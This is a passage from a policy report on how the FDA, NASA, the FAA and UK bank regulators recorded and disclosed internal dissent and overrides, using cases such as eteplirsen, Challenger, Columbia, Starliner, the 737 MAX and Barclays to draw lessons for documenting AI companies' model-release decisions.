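The FDA has less freedom than the NRC to decide what to publish. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires it to post its file on any drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approval. The file includes a summary of the disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. A senior official who disagrees with the summary has to write a separate review. The agency can remove trade secrets, and it names the staff who took part if they consent.

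The Act also bars both managers and the reviewer from altering a scientific review once it is final. A manager who disagrees must say so in a separate document, so the reader sees both opinions. An AI company could easily copy this rule. If Tarn had adopted it, the evaluator's result and the manager's doubts would both have survived intact, whatever the chief executive decided.

Because the files are public, researchers can count disagreements, which nobody could do for AI releases. MacGregor and colleagues (2020), in a study for *JAMA Network Open*, examined the files on more than 170 novel drugs approved between 2011 and 2015 and found recorded disagreement among the reviewers in a substantial minority. The study covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out cases where reviewers wanted to approve a drug and were overruled.

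The effect on staff is less certain. In a comparison of several organisations' procedures, Harrison noted that survey results at the FDA's drug centre improved because the centre made differing opinions much more visible, but gave no figures. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, examined channels for disagreement in six agencies, including the drug centre and NASA, and found that many federal employees considered such channels a waste of time and feared retaliation. The drug centre may have done better than the rest, since the finding covers all six agencies together, but the finding is still a reason not to rely too much on Harrison's note.

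### Who overruled whom on eteplirsen?

Eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys gradually lose the use of their muscles because their bodies make almost no dystrophin, a protein muscles need. Its manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, asked the FDA for accelerated approval. The FDA can grant this to a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that patients get better, if the drug changes something measurable that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

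The measurable change was in dystrophin. Among 12 boys treated for 48 weeks, the average level nearly tripled, from 0.16% to 0.44% of a healthy child's. The dispute was about whether so small an increase was likely to help.

An outside advisory committee voted 7 to 6 that the evidence on dystrophin wasn't good enough, and the FDA's review team agreed with the majority. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible, wrote that approval would give families false hope and called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". His superior, Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, decided in July 2016 to approve it. She argued that small amounts of dystrophin could matter, that the law allowed flexibility for a deadly disease with few treatments, and that the reviewers were asking for too much certainty.

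Unger appealed through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes. The board's chair, acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, sided with him on the evidence. Her report also recorded that Woodcock had talked about Sarepta's need for money and worried that, without approval, the company couldn't afford to keep developing similar drugs. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, had the final decision. He found that Woodcock had considered the opposing views, and he deferred to her judgement. The agency approved eteplirsen on 19 September and published the memos.

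The file contains almost everything that is missing from accounts of AI releases. It names the people who advised against approval, the person who overrode them and the person who could have reversed her decision, and it includes the reasons each of them gave. It also includes an awkward detail about the company's finances that an official statement would almost certainly have left out.

The FDA published the memos too late to affect its approval of eteplirsen, but others could act on the evidence. Anthem, a large American insurer, refused within weeks to cover the drug because its benefit was unproven. It might have done so without the memos, since the weakness of the trials was already well known. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018. The FDA had required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm the benefit, and five years after the approval that trial was still unfinished.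 So the objectors had good reason to worry that proof would be slow to arrive, although the delay doesn't show that the drug fails.

The episode also didn't stop senior officials from overruling reviewers. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, widened the approval of Elevidys, a Sarepta gene therapy for the same disease, against his reviewers' advice, and his memo is public too. The wider approval included patients who could no longer walk. After two such patients died of liver failure in 2025, the FDA restricted the treatment to patients who can walk. The agency ended up closer to the reviewers' position than to Marks's, though the deaths don't quite prove the reviewers right, because their main objection was that the trials didn't show a benefit.

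### Publishing rejections as well

Until 2025 the FDA usually kept its rejection letters secret, so the public depended on what companies chose to announce. Lurie and colleagues (2015), writing in the *BMJ*, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. Only about one in seven of the agency's statements appeared in a press release. When the FDA had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, the companies did not mention it about 40% of the time.

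In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for products it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for products it had never approved, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. Outsiders can now compare a company's announcement with the regulator's reasons. But the letters give the agency's conclusion without the staff debate behind it, so readers still can't tell whether some reviewers wanted to approve the drug.

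AI developers have no equivalent for a model they hold back, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Regulators are not companies

The NRC and the FDA are public agencies that publish their staff's disagreements about other organizations' products. Unger's memo embarrassed his superiors, but the FDA lost no sales because of it. Sarepta's scientists may have argued about eteplirsen just as fiercely, but the FDA's file wouldn't include those arguments. Nuclear plant owners don't publish their engineers' objections either, and the industry keeps its peer reviews of plants confidential. The precedent is therefore strongest for a regulator that reviews AI models before release, and the United States has no such regulator.

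A company would also take a legal risk that these agencies mostly avoid. If Tarn published the evaluator's warning and T4 then caused harm, the victims' lawyers would quote it in court. If Tarn kept the warning private, they might still obtain it, but only after suing and asking for it. Tarn's employees would also lack the job protections that federal staff have. If the chief executive refused to release the file, no freedom of information law would let an outsider request it.

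AI developers do for themselves much of the reviewing that the FDA does for drug companies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has much the same role as Unger's team had for eteplirsen, except that the person who can override the group also runs the company that wants to sell the product. This conflict of interest makes a record of overrides more useful at OpenAI than at the FDA, but it also makes OpenAI less likely to publish one voluntarily.

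## What did public inquiries into spaceflight and aviation accidents change?

NASA resembles an AI developer more than a regulator does, because it decides whether to fly its own missions and takes the blame when one fails. After the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia broke up, public inquiries worked out who had objected, who had heard the objections and who had made the decisions. Inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX did much the same for a private company. NASA and Congress then changed the rules on who can stop a launch or certify an aircraft, but later investigators kept finding some of the old problems.

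### The night before Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the joint's rubber O-rings had failed to seal.

NASA approved launches at four levels. Contractors certified their own hardware at Level IV, and project managers at NASA's centres reviewed it at Level III. Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore gave the final approval at Level I.

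The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, or Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening before the launch almost hour by hour. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. On a conference call, the company's vice president for engineering, Bob Lund, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but wouldn't launch against it. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch.

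Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided that Thiokol would recommend launching. Lund told the commission that he had always had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night he found himself trying, without success, to prove that they would fail.

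Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, confirmed to the commission that he personally decided not to warn Aldrich, though his deputy had advised him to. Around 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich to discuss rough seas that might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. Mulloy didn't mention the O-rings because he considered them a Level III issue that his level had resolved. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard a reassuring version at 5 a.m. and told nobody above him. He said the "reporting chain" didn't require it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

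Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they hadn't known about Thiokol's objection. Reinartz's and Mulloy's own testimony supports the claim that their superiors didn't know. The launch director added that he wouldn't have launched if he had known, but this is weak evidence of what he would have done, because anyone in his position would want to believe it afterwards.

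NASA already had an escalation path. Aldrich testified that its rules sent critical problems to him and then to Moore, but a lower-level manager first had to judge a problem critical. In 1985, Mulloy also formally restricted launches because of the O-rings, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. NASA had no rule requiring every level of management to consider waivers. Tarn, the imaginary AI company, had no rule on waivers.

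### Who asked for pictures of Columbia?

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three requests, each made to a different manager, for the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. One of the managers, Wayne Hale, reached a Defense Department representative, who began looking for suitable equipment.

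Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. She didn't find one and stopped the effort to get them. The engineers assessing the damage had asked through their own engineering managers, not through the mission's chain of command, so Ham didn't hear directly from the people who most wanted the images. The engineers also had to show that the damage was serious to get pictures, and they couldn't show that without pictures. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

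Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, had testified that bureaucracy also kept NASA from accepting the government mapping agency's offer of images. It is unknown whether images would have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied whether another shuttle could have rescued them, and concluded that a rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had understood the damage early enough.

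The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a safety organisation very different from the one the Rogers Commission criticised. NASA had created a new headquarters safety office after Challenger, but the programmes still paid for much of the work of checking their safety. As before the Challenger accident, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam strike.

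### Technical authority and formal dissent

The board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own budget from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could waive them.

NASA introduced a version of this in 2005 and revised it over the next two years. A programme manager still runs the programme, but officials for engineering, safety and crew health have their own line of authority up to NASA's administrator. If a decision leaves a risk to human safety, the relevant official must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will bear it, usually the astronauts, must consent. These officials don't depend on the programme for their funding, but many work alongside it at NASA's centres, so they are less separate from it than the board wanted.

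NASA also adopted a procedure for formal dissent, which works roughly like this:

1. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and what each recommends. If time is short, they can present the case orally.
2. They take it to the next level of management, and inform the level above that.
3. If the dissenter doesn't accept the answer, she can ask for the case to go up another level, and eventually to the administrator.

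This would have taken the decision about whom to tell away from Reinartz, but only if someone at Thiokol or Marshall had been willing to start the procedure. But nobody spoke when he asked on the conference call whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation. The procedure also lets a programme manager go ahead at his own risk during the dispute, provided he informs the next level up.

OpenAI made nearly the opposite change in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research.

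### What happened on Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule couldn't move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA staff then spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts could safely come home in the capsule.

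NASA released an investigation of Boeing's Starliner flight on 19 February 2026. Its investigators found that the wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. They interviewed 66 people about the organisation, and The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes several. Some felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe, the same complaint Lund made in 1986. The mission's management meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one to avoid missing the decision on how the crew would return. Another interviewee told investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed," according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026).

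A formal way to escalate concerns is of little use to someone who has reached that point. Roberto (2026), who had analysed an earlier failed mission, thought many of the same difficulties had returned. In their 2025 annual report, NASA's safety advisers also counted technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

Still, NASA made the cautious choice and sent Starliner back empty. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in space. During Starliner's return another thruster failed, leaving only one working thruster for one direction of control. Losing that one too would have killed anyone on board. The people who objected had a miserable summer, but unlike Boisjoly and Rocha, they got the decision they wanted.

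NASA was slower to judge its own conduct. *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* (Wattles, 2026) reports that the agency first let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself. NASA also didn't classify the flight as a mishap at the time. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, later attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. A member of the safety panel said that an early classification would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. The same panel had commended NASA's handling of the mission in its previous annual report, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, which suggests that an outside overseer can easily miss problems like those revealed in the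 66 interviews.

Isaacman's account also deserves some caution. He took over in December 2025, so he was mostly criticising his predecessors, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) mentions that he had twice flown on a capsule made by Boeing's competitor. But the interviews took place before he arrived, and the investigators finished in November.

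NASA redacted a lot of the technical detail, partly at Boeing's direction, but much less of the section on how people made decisions. An AI developer that wants to keep its designs secret can therefore still publish an account of its meetings.

### How Boeing employees certified Boeing's aircraft

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, Boeing's MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

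The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs in the United States. It doesn't have the staff to check every part, so it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, selected employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether a component meets the rules, while Boeing pays them and manages their careers. A good argument for this arrangement is that the employees know the aircraft far better than a visiting inspector could. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound.

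It depends on those employees telling the FAA what they know. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, documents several cases in which they didn't. One employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, according to Business Jet Traveler, but didn't relay them to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately. In an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't give the FAA that test result either.

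Even information that reached the FAA didn't always get to the people who needed it. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the aircraft's development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about this, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training didn't. The information failed to pass between offices, whereas at NASA in 1986 the objection didn't reach the more senior people who made the decision.

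The House staff also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In one case, the specialists wanted the MAX's rudder cables better protected if an engine broke apart. Outsiders learned they had been overruled years after the FAA certified the aircraft.

### The 2020 law and the 2024 panel

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It addressed several of these failures quite directly:

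- Manufacturers must tell the FAA how any system that acts without a pilot's command works and how it can fail. A knowing violation can cost up to $1 million.
- The FAA must approve each employee who does delegated work, and appoint an adviser whom that employee can contact.
- Managers may not interfere with delegated work, and a company may not stop these employees from talking to the FAA.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical systems until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

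All of this information goes to the regulator, so the law did little to inform the public. DeFazio and Larsen (2020), the two Democrats who led the House inquiry, had urged the FAA to publish the data behind its decision to let the MAX fly again. The FAA released a summary but withheld technical documents as confidential business information, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that it could.

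The law also required an expert panel to examine manufacturers that do delegated work. Its February 2024 report on Boeing made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found a gap between what senior managers believed about the company's safety culture and what other employees experienced. Many employees doubted that their reports would stay anonymous, whereas airline pilots have long been able to report mistakes in confidence to an outside body. Boeing had reorganised the staff who did the delegated work to give managers fewer chances to interfere, but managers could still retaliate through pay and by choosing whom to lay off first.

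The panel's finding is a warning about rules against retaliation, because the law had banned interference three years earlier. A ban covers what a manager does to an employee because of a decision, but this is much harder to detect when it happens through an annual pay review.

A month before the report, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel at the factory and put it back without the bolts, and that Boeing had no record of the removal. The 2020 law was mostly about design, so it might not have prevented this even if everyone had followed it.

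### Publicity, deaths, law or money?

Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of publicity on these reforms from other causes, because the inquiries followed deaths and often led to new laws or funding. The closest thing to a test of what happens after an accident without full publicity is the period between the two MAX crashes. In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency kept the estimate internal and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after most other countries had done so. The public first saw the estimate in December 2019, at the hearing printed in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

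So the first crash and the agency's private knowledge weren't enough. Publishing the estimate would probably have made it hard for airlines to keep selling seats, and pilots would have demanded answers, but this is a guess because nobody tried it.

Legal compulsion gave the regulator the right to approve a company's staff, which publicity alone could not have done. But Congress later relaxed part of its own law, which had set a deadline of December 2022 after which new airliners would need a more modern system of cockpit alerts. When two versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them and asked for other safety improvements.

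Money seems to help reforms last. The 2020 law authorised $27 million a year for three years for the FAA to hire more specialists. After Challenger, Congress paid for a replacement shuttle, but the programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed decisions at the White House and in Congress as well as at NASA. An agency whose budget is shrinking will find it hard to keep the staff it needs for the stronger safety checks it has promised.

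Starliner is the best evidence of what publicity does on its own, because nobody died and Congress passed no law in response. NASA published the criticism, reclassified the flight and promised not to put another crew on Starliner until it had corrected the technical causes. It appears to be keeping that promise, since Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts won't board one until 2028. But NASA might have waited even without the publicity, because the helium leaks and propulsion failures were still unresolved in March 2026, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026).

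### Most of it came too late

| Case | When staff raised the problem | When the public could read about it | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | January 1986 | February 1986 | Seven people died |
| Columbia | January 2003 | August 2003, in full | Seven people died |
| 737 MAX | 2016 | 2019 and 2020 | 346 people died |
| Starliner | Summer 2024 | February 2026 | NASA sent the capsule home empty |

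The inquiries' recommendations also had mixed results. A group that checked NASA's work after the Columbia accident found that it had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next shuttle flight. One of the three it had not met was to stop the fuel tank from shedding foam. NASA launched Discovery anyway in July 2005, and a large piece of foam came off but missed the shuttle.

In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, refused to approve the next shuttle launch because foam might still break loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overrode them, arguing that a delay would force later flights into a dangerous rush before the shuttle's retirement. O'Connor and Scolese wrote their dissent on the flight's readiness certificate but didn't appeal, because the astronauts could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. O'Connor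 had held the same job in 2003, when a colleague told him about the request for pictures of Columbia and he left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

NASA told reporters about the disagreement more than two weeks before the launch, so Griffin had to defend the override in public while he could still change his mind. The shuttle flew on 4 July and landed safely, which doesn't prove that he was right about the risk.

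## What happened when banks had to record who is responsible for what?

Michael Griffin had to defend the shuttle launch in public because everyone knew the decision was his. After the 2008 financial crisis, few British bankers were in that position. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and the United Kingdom tried to solve it by law. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to record which senior manager is responsible for what. The rules began to apply to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later.

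Two regulators run the scheme. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

### Statements and maps

A bank's most senior decision-makers need a regulator's approval before they start work. They include the chief executive, the heads of finance, risk and operations, and the directors who chair the board and its audit, risk and pay committees. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the two documents that set out what these people are responsible for.

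A *statement of responsibilities* covers one manager. Some duties come with the job. For example, the head of finance manages the bank's financial resources and reports on them to the board. The bank must assign certain other duties, called prescribed responsibilities, to a senior manager of its choice. These include responsibility for the bank's culture, its whistleblowing arrangements and its use of outside suppliers.

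A *management responsibilities map* describes how the whole bank is managed and governed. *Embedding the Senior Manager and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (Jones, 2020), a presentation for the consultancy Deloitte, explains that regulators can use the map to find who is responsible for every area. If nobody is responsible for an area, the map should show this before anything goes wrong there. A similar law would have required Tarn, the imaginary AI company, to name someone responsible for following its safety framework. That person would have had a good reason to ask who could waive the framework's rules.

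The next layer of staff are people whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Their employer, rather than a regulator, has to certify every year that they are fit for the job. Nearly all staff must also follow conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence.

A senior manager is liable for a failure in her area only if she didn't take "reasonable steps" to keep that area under control. Regulators consider the size and complexity of the firm, how long she had been in the job, and whether she delegated sensibly and monitored the results. In an enforcement case the regulator has to prove that she fell short, but she can defend herself much more easily if she kept a record of what she did and why.

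Tarn's chief executive would have had some trouble meeting this test because she rejected her committee's written advice partly for commercial reasons. Her best defence would be a note written at the time explaining why she thought the network test overstated the danger.

### What the public can see

Anyone can look up a bank's approved senior managers and their roles on the Financial Services Register, and a public directory lists certified staff. The statements and maps go only to the regulators, so a customer can find out who a bank's chief risk officer is, but not whether that person or the head of lending is responsible for a particular kind of loan.

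Outsiders also learn little about the approvals. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, because a firm can withdraw an application before the decision. Some of those 98 people may have failed the regulator's checks and others may have changed their minds, but the published figures don't distinguish between them.

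### What banks told their regulator

The PRA studied the scheme in 2019 and 2020. It questioned its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and sent a survey to 140 firms, of which 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% said the scheme had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the teams who ran it inside firms. Almost all firms said handovers between managers had improved, but fewer than half said their whistleblowing procedures had. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the scheme had helped them hold individuals to account.

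These figures are probably too favourable, because banks have a reason to give positive answers to a survey from their own regulator. The PRA itself advised some caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. Sample size is a smaller problem than this bias, because 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 fairly well, and surveying more firms would not remove the bias. There was also no comparison group, since the rules applied to every bank from the same month.

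The Banking Standards Board's annual survey of bank employees is a more independent source. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019, 66% did. The improvement is believable, but the survey covered a growing group of employees, and banks were under pressure to change for other reasons too.

Records of what firms did are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting the variable pay of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious risk events. The PRA couldn't show that the scheme had made these cuts larger or more frequent. Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. Senior managers held about 7,850 posts, and in about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such reports about them, a total it called modest.

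### Few investigations and fewer penalties

The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between the start of 2016 and late 2020, when 16 were still open. The cases it had brought by then mostly concerned breaches of older rules. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports 34 investigations and one successful enforcement action by the FCA, based on a freedom of information request. The two regulators' totals can't be added together, because both may investigate the same person.

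The PRA sees the scheme mainly as a tool for day-to-day supervision, so it thinks the number of cases is a poor measure of whether the scheme works. When its supervisors find a problem, they increasingly write to the bank and ask which senior manager will fix it. Sam Woods, the PRA's head, said in 2018 that supervisors would ask who was "on the hook" for each priority. If this works, the bank fixes the problem and there is nothing to investigate. But a regulator that was reluctant to take on powerful people could give the same explanation for having so few cases. The evaluation has no evidence that banks fixed problems faster once a named manager was responsible, which would help to show whether the PRA's explanation is right.

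### The Barclays chief executive and the anonymous letter

Jes Staley was chief executive of Barclays, a large British bank. On 21 June 2016 one of its directors received an anonymous letter, supposedly from a shareholder. It criticised the bank's hiring of an employee and questioned how Staley had handled concerns about the same man at a previous company. Three days later a second letter, supposedly from Barclays staff, made similar complaints.

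Staley thought the first letter was a malicious attack by an outsider. On 28 June he asked the bank's security staff to find out who wrote it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) describes what happened next:

- On 29 June senior colleagues, including the head of compliance and the general counsel, advised him not to try, because the letters might count as whistleblowing. He accepted this and the security staff stopped.
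- On 8 July the compliance department told him by phone that the allegations about the hiring process looked unsubstantiated, and that it wouldn't try to identify the author in these circumstances. He wrongly concluded that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing and that the decision was now his. He didn't check this or write it down.
- On 11 July he told the security staff that he had clearance to try again. They learned when and where the sender had bought the postage, but failed to get video footage and never identified anyone.

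The board found out in early 2017, investigated, and told the regulators, who fined Staley a combined £642,430 in May 2018. The fine was about 14% of a year's pay, after a discount for settling early. The Bank of England announced it as the first case under the senior managers rules. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he had lacked integrity. He kept his job. Barclays was not penalised, as the Law Gazette reported, but had to report to the regulators each year until the end of 2020 on how it handled whistleblowing.

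The regulators didn't need a responsibilities map to identify Staley, the chief executive, and the rule he broke applies to almost everyone in a bank. The case was fairly simple because it was clear who had the right to decide whether anyone was allowed to try to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In practice, that was the compliance department, so the regulators could show that Staley had taken a decision that belonged to someone else.

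Staley also had more authority in practice than Barclays' procedures gave him. Compliance staff had told the security team that tracing an anonymous author wasn't acceptable, yet the team started again on his word. Nothing in the FCA's account suggests that anyone checked with compliance. Even with a map showing who was responsible for whistleblowing, a security officer might still not have questioned the chief executive.

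The notice is close to the decision record that AI developers don't publish. It gives the date of each instruction, the job titles of the people who advised against the search, and Staley's reasons for going ahead. It names nobody else at the bank. However, it appeared almost two years after the events, and no tribunal tested its account because Staley had settled.

In Staley's second case, the FCA found that he had recklessly approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA containing two misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the findings of breaches and a ban on holding senior posts in finance, according to the FCA (2025). The final penalty was £1,107,306.92, according to *FCA gives James Staley until August 6th to pay £1.1M fine*, from FX News Group. When only a regulator sees information, nobody else can spot an error, so its accuracy depends more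 on the personal risk of misleading the regulator.

### Paperwork and self-protection

Firms complain most about the paperwork. Some told the government that they carried out thousands of individual assessments a year to certify staff, and that the certificate had become a formality. Others had to update statements of responsibilities whenever someone covered for a colleague or a reporting line changed. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports these complaints and confirms that the government and the regulators want to halve the burden.

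The FCA estimates that the scheme costs firms £434.5 million a year, according to the law firm Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). It covers about 139,000 people, so the cost is roughly £3,100 per person. The regulators' latest proposals would save about 53% of the total, or £230 million, with £133 million of that from ending certification. The maps of responsibilities therefore don't seem to be the main expense. An AI developer that had to map the responsibilities of a few dozen senior people would probably pay very little.

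Managers may also protect themselves at the expense of good decisions. Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the scheme had made the industry more risk-averse, and some blamed uncertainty about how much they needed to document. But 93% said people still made decisions at the right level, and the rest tended to push decisions too high up.

The scheme was presumably meant to produce some extra caution. An AI executive who hesitates to release a model because she will be personally responsible for it may be doing what outsiders want. But she might instead commission reports that would look good in an investigation, without making the model any safer. The PRA's survey can't show which kind of caution the banks developed.

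### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and both regulators proposed a first set of changes in July 2025, and the regulators' new rules took effect on 24 April 2026. Under the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), a firm has up to six months after a significant change in responsibilities to send the PRA the new statement and map. If responsibilities change several times in that period, it only has to send the latest version. A bank could therefore move responsibility for a failing business from one manager to another and back within six months without the PRA receiving a document that shows it, although the bank must keep its own records up to date throughout.

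On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed to go much further:

| Information | Who sees it now | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and maps | Firm and regulators | Firms keep them up to date but stop sending in revised versions |
| Directory of certified staff | Everyone | Close it |
| Checks on new senior managers | Regulators, before the manager starts | For some posts, the firm does the checks and notifies the regulator |

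The posts that would need only a notification include the head of internal audit and the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). It is odd to relax approval for the people who check on the executives, though they would remain personally accountable under the same rules. Regulators would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and board chairs. Applications to the PRA for approval are expected to fall by about 43%, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

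The regulators acknowledge that a lighter burden may bring more risk, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026). The consultation runs until 22 January 2027. Several of the changes depend on a bill that Parliament has yet to pass. The regulators hope to bring in the new rules in the second half of 2027.

### Telling the regulator or telling everyone

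The maps are useful to the PRA because its supervisors meet the banks regularly, can ask for a named person to fix a problem, and can penalise that person later. The EU's AI Office, which gets a similar allocation of responsibilities from developers that sign the code, could do some of this. California's Office of Emergency Services couldn't, so a map sent there would achieve much less.

Publicity may discourage the use of one part of the scheme. Regulators may approve a manager for a limited time or on conditions, for example while she learns a new skill. They made only 24 time-limited approvals in the first four and a half years, and no conditional ones. The law normally requires them to publish a formal notice of such an approval, and the PRA thinks this puts candidates off. The Treasury agrees that the notices carry a stigma, and plans to drop the requirement where a firm asks for the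 limit and the regulator accepts it. The formal procedure is also slow and legalistic, so publicity may be only part of the reason for the small number of approvals.

Because the maps are confidential, researchers can't compare a bank's map with what later went wrong there, as they could compare the FDA's published reviews with what happened to the drugs. The debate over the reforms has therefore relied heavily on what firms say about the scheme and its costs. Most organisations that answered the Treasury's consultation were financial firms, which bear those costs, or their trade associations.

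If the October proposals go through, the regulators will also see less. They might not discover that a bank's map is outdated until they ask for it, quite possibly after something has gone wrong.

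## Does publicity make people less candid?

British banks send their maps of responsibilities to regulators in confidence, and would probably write them more cautiously if journalists could read them. AI developers could say the same about records of their release decisions. If the evaluator at Tarn, the imaginary company, expects to see her words in a newspaper, she may keep her doubts about T4 to herself, or voice them without writing them down. She and her colleagues may also settle the matter informally and hold the official meeting only for show.

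In 1974, the US Supreme Court accepted that publicity can make people less candid, writing that "those who expect public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor" (quoted in Prat 2005, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*). The court still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes, because it thought the need for evidence in a criminal trial outweighed the need for confidentiality.

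### Why an expert may ignore her own evidence

Prat distinguishes between seeing what an expert did and seeing how it turned out. An employer who sees the results learns something useful and does no harm. Seeing the action as well can backfire, because an expert who wants to look capable may favour recommendations that look clever over those the evidence supports.

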